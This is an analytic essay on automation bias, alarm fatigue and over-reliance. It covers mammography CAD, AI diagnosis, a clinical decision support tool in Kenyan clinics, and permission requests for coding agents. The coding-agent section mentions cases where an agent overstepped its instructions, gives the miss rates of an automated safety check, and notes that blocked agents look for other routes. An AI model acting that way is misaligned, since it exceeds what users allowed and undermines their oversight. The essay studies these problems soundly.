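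A later eye-tracking experiment, reported by Gommers and colleagues in 2025, supports part of this account. The 12 radiologists looked directly at about 9.5% of the breast area with AI support and 11.1% without it, and they distinguished cancers from harmless cases better with the support. Searching a smaller area can therefore be efficient, provided that the software directs attention to the right places.

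In the second mechanism, readers treat prompts as diagnoses. Readers in the CAD study were not supposed to withdraw a decision to recall a woman after seeing the prompts. A reader who changed "recall" to "no recall" because the software had not marked the suspicious area was treating the missing prompt as evidence that the area was healthy. The contingent criterion model partly justifies this, since an area is less likely to be cancerous if a good detector leaves it unmarked. But the designers did not intend the software to be used this way, and the reader could easily give a missing prompt too much weight.

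The third mechanism is a raised threshold for recall. A cautious reader working alone might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious spot. With CAD, the same reader might wait for a prompt and, if none appears, not recall her. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable, because a screening programme can handle only so many recalls. If prompts lead to more of them, readers have to be stricter about other cases.

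Suppose a reader working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers. With CAD, the reader finds eight more that the software marks but misses three of the original 80 that it doesn't mark. The total rises to 85, but three women are worse off because of the software. A hospital that looked only at the total would see an improvement and have no reason to investigate the three missed cancers.

Alberdi and colleagues also describe something close to the cry-wolf effect that can occur within a single image, without long experience of false alarms. If a correct prompt appears among several obviously false ones, the reader may conclude that the software has failed on this case and dismiss them all. That could explain their evidence that some readers did worse even when the software had marked the cancer.

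### What students did with the prompts

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) tested different ways of showing prompts. Students learned to recognise cancers in mammograms, then judged 1,000 images in each of two conditions. In each condition, 100 of the images contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted into a normal mammogram.

A simulated CAD system marked 60 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 of the images and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 images without a cancer. About 20% of its marks were therefore on a cancer, and 97% of the images it left unmarked had no cancer.

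In the first experiment, the prompts either appeared automatically with the image or were available on request after the student had answered. In the second, they appeared either automatically or after every answer, and the student could then change it. The results for 19 students in the first experiment and 20 in the second were:

| | Cancers missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: automatic prompts | 26% | 30% |
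| First experiment: prompts on request | 32% | 17% |
| Second experiment: automatic prompts | 29% | No significant difference between the two |
| Second experiment: prompts after every answer | 21% | No significant difference between the two |

Students missed many more cancers when the computer-aided detection (CAD) prompt was in the wrong place or absent than when it was correct. They also reported cancer in healthy images more often when there was a prompt. Kunar attributes this to over-reliance, since her earlier experiments found that people were worse at finding cancers with wrong or missing prompts than with no CAD.

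The students had little chance to learn that the prompts were wrong four times out of five, because Kunar gave them no feedback during the task. They were also already looking at the image, so inspecting a marked area took less effort than going to a patient's room. For both reasons, they may have been less likely to stop paying attention to the prompts than the alarm findings would suggest.

When students had to request the prompts, they did so on only 34% of trials, and hardly more often when a cancer was present than when it was not. The option to request prompts reduced false positives but increased misses. So people may follow prompts they are shown but not ask for them, which fits the earlier suggestion that people choose whichever response takes less effort.

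Kunar recommends always showing the prompts after the reader has made a first decision, which worked best in her experiments. But when a prompt was correct, students missed 11% of the cancers if it appeared after their answer and 6% if it appeared automatically. They may have been reluctant to change their answer. They also looked only briefly the second time, taking about half a second to respond, compared with 1.25 seconds the first time.

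The best display may therefore depend on how accurate the software is. Delayed prompts helped mainly when the software marked the wrong place. Suppose it correctly marked 90 of 100 cancers, and students missed each type of case as often as they did here. Automatic prompts would then lead to fewer misses overall, because delayed prompts would cause more misses among those 90 cancers than they prevented among the other ten. Professional readers might respond differently, so a hospital would need to test this with its own staff and software.

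### AI systems that give a diagnosis

Many AI systems go further than CAD and give a verdict, including an explicit "normal". Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If so, misses would be particularly harmful, because doctors would stop looking. The experiments on wrong AI output suggest false positives can be highly persuasive too.

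In an early experiment, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to decide whether 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. The radiologists read the images once without AI and three times with results from a sham AI system. The researchers made 12 of these results wrong, eight of them false positives and four of them false negatives. For the images with wrong results, the radiologists' error rates were:

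| | AI result falsely positive | AI result falsely negative |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | 3% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 86% | 33% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 81% | 27% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 81% | 21% |

When the radiologists believed that the result would be kept in the file and the AI drew no box, false positives from the AI raised their error rate by 35 percentage points and false negatives raised it by 30. Measured as shifts in the decision threshold used in signal detection theory, the effects were about 1.0 and 1.5 standard deviations, which would suggest that false negatives had the larger effect. But there were only four false-negative images, so six radiologists gave 24 answers in each condition. The two sets of images also differed in difficulty, and even without AI, the radiologists wanted a follow-up scan for about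 half of the false-positive images.

The session without AI also always came first. Seeing the images again could have changed the radiologists' answers, though this alone is unlikely to have caused such large increases in errors.

Another 2023 experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, also found that experience gives only partial protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The most experienced group gave the right rating for 82% of images when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more influenced than the others by suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. Some of these errors would have occurred without any suggestion, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that radiologists routinely discount positive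 advice.

These experiments measured how a wrong result affects the decision about the same image, whereas the alarm findings mostly concern how earlier errors affect responses to later signals. A radiologist could accept one false positive today and still become more sceptical after a hundred of them. To test this, researchers would have to give different radiologists systems with different balances of false positives and false negatives, as Inkpen and colleagues did with volunteers in an online game.

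Recent screening trials provide better evidence about whether AI helps than about why. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. In results published in 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. So any automation bias in this programme did not outweigh the benefits. But the system both organised the radiologists' work and advised them, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

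A German study called PRAIM, published in 2025, included something much like Kunar's delayed prompts. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the software considered it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to look again. The alert appeared in about 1.5% of roughly 261,000 examinations with AI support and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least one alert in 20 was for a real cancer. Despite their low PPV, such alerts may not produce a cry-wolf effect, because they were rare, arrived when the image was already open and were easy to check. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so a comparison of cancers found with and without it is less reliable than in a randomised trial.

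Even after a radiologist learns how far to trust a system, that knowledge may become outdated. Challen and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney injury that gave more false positives as the condition became less common. Its PPV, the share of its warnings that were correct, would have fallen even though its threshold stayed the same. People who had learned to accept its warnings might keep accepting them when they no longer should, especially if nobody told them which warnings had been wrong.

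### Comparing the four systems

From monitors to AI diagnoses, the main concern changes from ignoring the system to following it too much. It is tempting to conclude that people treat advice and alarms differently, but much else changes along the way:

| | Bedside monitor | Prescribing alert | Mammogram prompt | AI diagnosis or risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Emergencies are rare | Serious harm is rare, but some warnings apply to many patients | Under 1% of screened women have cancer, though experiments often use more | Low in screening, often much higher in experiments and among patients with symptoms |
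| Interruption | Sounds and messages during other work | Stops the doctor while ordering | None, because the reader is already looking | Usually little, unless the system also sends alerts |
| Checking | Going to the patient | Reading the alert and perhaps the patient's record | A second look, then perhaps more tests | A second look, then perhaps a scan or biopsy |
| Usual measure | Response time | Overrides | Missed cancers and false recalls | Diagnostic errors |

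The base rate matters particularly because it affects people even without a machine. In an experiment that Kunar cites, people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. A radiologist may therefore be less willing to conclude that an image shows cancer in ordinary screening than in an experiment where cancers are common. If the radiologist follows AI advice more readily in the experiment, the higher base rate could be the reason, both because positive advice is more often right and because the radiologist is already more inclined to see cancer.

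Studies of systems that interrupt people also differ from studies of advice in almost every other way. Kunar's students followed prompts that were right only 20% of the time, whereas nurses left many monitor alarms unanswered for several minutes. But the nurses had other patients to care for, and most had worked with such alarms for years, while the students had one task and no feedback. The contrast fits the idea that people ignore interruptions more readily than advice, but it's a weak test of that idea.

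Liability may push doctors towards following positive advice. In Bernstein's experiment, radiologists accepted false positives slightly more often when they thought the AI result would stay in the patient's file. In 2025, Bernstein and other colleagues gave mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided against the radiologist when an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI system had missed it too.

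A radiologist who expects such judgements has a reason to accept "present" even when the PPV is low. This reason would remain after a run of false positives, unlike a general belief that the system is accurate. The radiologist has less reason to worry about agreeing with a wrong "absent". The same AI system could therefore produce more compliance in a hospital that fears lawsuits than in one that doesn't, even if its errors and its users' experience of them were identical.

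Nurses also face consequences for missed alarms. But after a patient's death in 2010, federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing factor, according to Drew and colleagues. That explanation puts some of the blame on the number of alarms. A radiologist who overrules a single AI result may find it harder to make that defence, particularly if the software had marked the cancer's exact location.

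## Do the findings apply to language-model assistants?

Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can act as both alarms and advisers within a few minutes. A programmer might ask one to tidy a folder of code. The assistant proposes a plan, stops to request permission to delete some files, and refuses to copy a password that it finds there. The alarm findings bear on these three behaviours in different ways:

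| | Warning or permission request | Answer or recommendation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | An interruption about a possible problem | A judgement or proposed action | Nothing to accept or reject |
| False positive | Interrupting over something harmless | Reporting a problem that doesn't exist | Refusing a harmless request |
| Miss | Carrying on silently with something harmful | Denying or leaving out a real problem | Answering a harmful request |
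| Alarm findings that could apply | Cry-wolf effect, alarm fatigue, reliance on silence | Separate effects on compliance and reliance, if the answer is a yes or a no | Mainly the trade-off between the two errors |

The findings about alarms apply least well to refusals. Making an assistant refuse more readily produces more needless refusals and fewer harmful answers, as with any threshold. But the user has no recommendation to follow and can only rephrase the request, give up or look elsewhere. Someone who meets many needless refusals might decide that a refusal is no sign of danger, which would resemble the cry-wolf effect. Misses, where the assistant gives a harmful answer, are unlikely to have a matching effect on reliance, because a user who gets the answer they wanted may not regard it as an error, even if it harms someone else.

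### A language model that checks clinicians' work

AI Consult, a tool for clinicians, combines an alarm with a recommender. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o model reviews it and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green is a check mark that means no concerns. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although they can then leave their decision unchanged. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold. She received a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with a suggestion to check his heart. When she did, she heard a sign of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

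Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access. The software ran silently for the other half, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, between January and April 2025.

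| Share of visits | Alerts shown: start | Alerts shown: end | Alerts hidden: start | Alerts hidden: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response in any category was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Final response in any category was red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% | 40% |

At first, the alerts made little difference to how often a visit ended with a red response. By the end, clinicians who saw the alerts had half as many visits end that way as clinicians who didn't, and they also triggered fewer red alerts. If alarm fatigue had set in, the alerts would have become less effective over time.

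To get this result, however, Penda made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the other clinicians, and told each clinician how their share of visits left in red compared with their peers'. The study can't show what would have happened without these efforts. The clinicians who left the most visits in red also got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were generally disengaged, but fatigue would produce the same pattern.

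Clinicians could also have lowered their score by writing notes that met the software's criteria. As a partial check, independent physicians reviewed the written records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts during the main study period. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with alerts and 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49% with alerts and 57% without. But the physicians saw only the records, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

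The physicians' ratings also give a rough idea of how reliable each colour was. The physicians judged that there were treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. These figures are not the PPV and NPV of the alerts as clinicians first saw them, because clinicians had already fixed some of the problems. Still, a clinician who relied on green, which meant "no concerns", would have let many errors through. The study didn't measure whether green made clinicians less careful.

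Penda had added the green mark because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. It had also loosened the software's criteria for missing details of a patient's history, because they triggered red alerts too often. Penda's team gave alert fatigue as a reason for setting thresholds carefully, and some clinicians complained of it in a survey, but nobody measured it separately.

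A later trial of the tool offered clinicians no extra incentives to use it. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. A panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%.

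If the advice was as good as the panel thought, false positives don't explain this incomplete compliance well. Appropriate advice can still be unnecessary, though, and a clinician may know that the patient has already left for the pharmacy. Even so, the panel judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions involved following some or all of it. Most of these were probably cases where clinicians followed only part of some good advice, a category that a simple count of accepted and rejected alerts would not include.

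The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. One of the researchers estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

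### Do people read permission requests?

A coding agent is a language-model assistant that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking some actions. The type of action usually triggers the request, whether or not the particular action looks dangerous, so these requests are like alarms with an extremely low threshold. If most of the actions are harmless, most of the requests are false alarms.

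Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These are the developer's own figures, published to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. But if 97% of the requested actions are fine, a user who reads every request carefully will also approve 97%.

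Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything. That is a weak comparison, since people can reject a safe plan because they want something else. The difference between 93% and 97% doesn't show growing fatigue either, because the agent may have become better at choosing actions in the meantime.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative, because the researchers knew which request should be refused. Partway through a coding session, they replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

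This looks like the cry-wolf effect, in which people approve a dangerous request after many harmless ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different sessions. People who approve without reading also get through requests faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who had already answered 50. A stronger test would randomize the position of the dangerous command and compare testers who had spent the same amount of time on the task.

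Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure. They may have developed the habit of approving commands in their own work. They may also have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic told them it was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. I take the experiment as good evidence that people often fail to read these requests, and as suggestive evidence that they get worse as requests accumulate.

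Usage data can show whether people hand over more control with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they gain experience. Anthropic called this a steady accumulation of trust, but added that some of the rise may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves (text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Users who dislike the agent may also leave early, which would raise the share even if nobody changed their behaviour.

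Switching off permission requests is equivalent to disabling a bedside monitor. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, which it infers rather than measures. The reports also can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

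In 31 of the reports, the request didn't tell the user enough. A request to run a short setup script, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Someone who approves it may be paying attention and still have nothing to check. The alarm experiments suggest that people check doubtful signals when checking is quick and conclusive, so a request that showed which files would change might get more attention than one that appeared less often but showed only the command.

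Other papers also assert fatigue more often than they measure it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns of a high risk of fatigue, citing earlier privacy research. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, more cautiously suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. A collision warning doesn't come back in a different form after the driver dismisses it. If refusing a request leads to more requests, people have a reason to approve that is unrelated to false alarms.

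### Fewer requests at the price of more misses

The automated check in Claude Code faces the same trade-off as any detector. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 of its employees' real actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The table applies those error rates to 10,000 actions of which 10 are dangerous, an invented base rate:

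| | Ask about everything | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped | 100% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0% | 6.6% | 17% |
| Actions stopped in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 860 | about 48 |
| PPV | 0.1% | 1% | 17% |

Asking the user to approve every action catches every dangerous one only if the user reads every request. The two-stage check misses 17% of dangerous actions, though that figure is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases. If users asked about every action catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, the two-stage check is far better. A user who caught more than 83% would do better without it.

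Claude Code usually doesn't show these blocked actions to the user. The agent looks for another way to do the task, and manual approvals return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The false positives therefore mostly slow the agent down. But a user who no longer sees requests relies entirely on the check to block unsafe actions, and is badly placed to notice the ones it misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

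An alternative would be to show people only the 48 flagged actions. Meyer's analysis predicts that they would take these requests more seriously, since one in six would be real instead of one in a thousand. Anthropic's experiment compared people with the check, so it did not test this prediction.

### Comments on code and expressions of doubt

Some assistants review code written by a person or another program and comment on suspected bugs. Like alarms, these comments arrive unrequested, but they concern work the developer is already looking at. The alarm findings offer only a prediction of how developers would respond when many of the comments are wrong.

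By the earlier rule for when to check, if a check takes two minutes and a missed bug wastes an hour, comments are worth checking even when only 4% are right. If the correct comments are about untidy code that would waste five minutes later, at least 40% have to be right. So a share of wrong comments that is tolerable in a tool that finds serious bugs could be too high in one that mostly finds untidy code.

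A low rate of accepted comments would not establish fatigue, just as a high override rate does not establish it among doctors. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to place the same correct comment among few or many wrong ones, as with prescribing alerts. They could also check for the effect that Alberdi and colleagues proposed for mammograms, in which several obviously false prompts make a correct one beside them less believable.

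An assistant can also give a doubtful answer and admit the doubt. "I'm not certain, but" then works like the "warning" level of a likelihood alarm, and its value depends on how well it picks out the wrong answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong:

| | Hedges selectively | Hedges almost always |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers among them | 15 | 19 |
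| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 50% | 21% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 7% | 10% |

The hedge is in effect an alarm about the assistant's own errors, and an assistant that hedges on almost every answer is prone to false alarms. Its users would have good reason to ignore the hedge, even though it accompanies 19 of the 20 wrong answers.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether showing a system's confidence or explaining its predictions helps people decide when to trust it. Spillner and colleagues cite some studies in which these signals helped people trust the system appropriately, and others in which they had no effect or led people to accept more wrong advice. In an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, advice on logic puzzles helped people much more when its confidence labels were right.

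Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment is closer to using an assistant because the advice came from GPT-4. An explanation with signs of uncertainty did not make people more hesitant than a plain recommendation did. The explanation may have made the advice more persuasive while the signs of uncertainty made it less so, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A better test would keep the wording of each answer the same except for the expression of doubt, and vary whether the doubtful answers were less accurate.

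### One answer, many claims

Most of what assistants write is more than a yes or a no. Someone who asks how to treat a sprained ankle may get ten claims about rest, ice, painkillers and when to see a doctor. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only about 60% of such answers will be free of errors. A user who judges whole answers will then find the assistant wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a user who judges each claim, and the two could reasonably respond to it very differently.

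The user may also accept eight claims in an answer, check one and ignore another. An overall measure of whether they followed the answer would not show this, as it would not for the partly followed alerts at Penda. Some wrong claims name the wrong option when some action was needed, so they are neither false positives nor misses.

Researchers can calculate something like a positive predictive value for a language-model assistant by checking what share of the problems it states are real. A negative predictive value is much harder to calculate because it requires a count of negative outputs, and nobody can count everything an open-ended answer correctly leaves out. Researchers can therefore test whether false warnings reduce compliance with later ones, but they can't properly test whether misses reduce reliance until they decide which cautions each answer should have included.

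Users can't easily learn from a warning that an assistant failed to give. In three cases at Penda, Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. These omissions were discovered because Penda has a system for reporting harm to patients and reviews each report. A person who gets the same incomplete answer at home may never connect it with what happens later, and so may keep taking the lack of a warning as a sign of safety, however often the assistant wrongly omits one.

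A designer can make some answers fit the scheme again by requiring the assistant to give explicit verdicts. AI Consult had to give separate colours for the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, so it gave a verdict even when it found nothing wrong. An assistant that answers questions about medicines could work through a fixed list, such as pregnancy, allergies and other drugs, and mark each item as a concern or not. Its misses could then be counted, and users could learn which of its reassurances to doubt.
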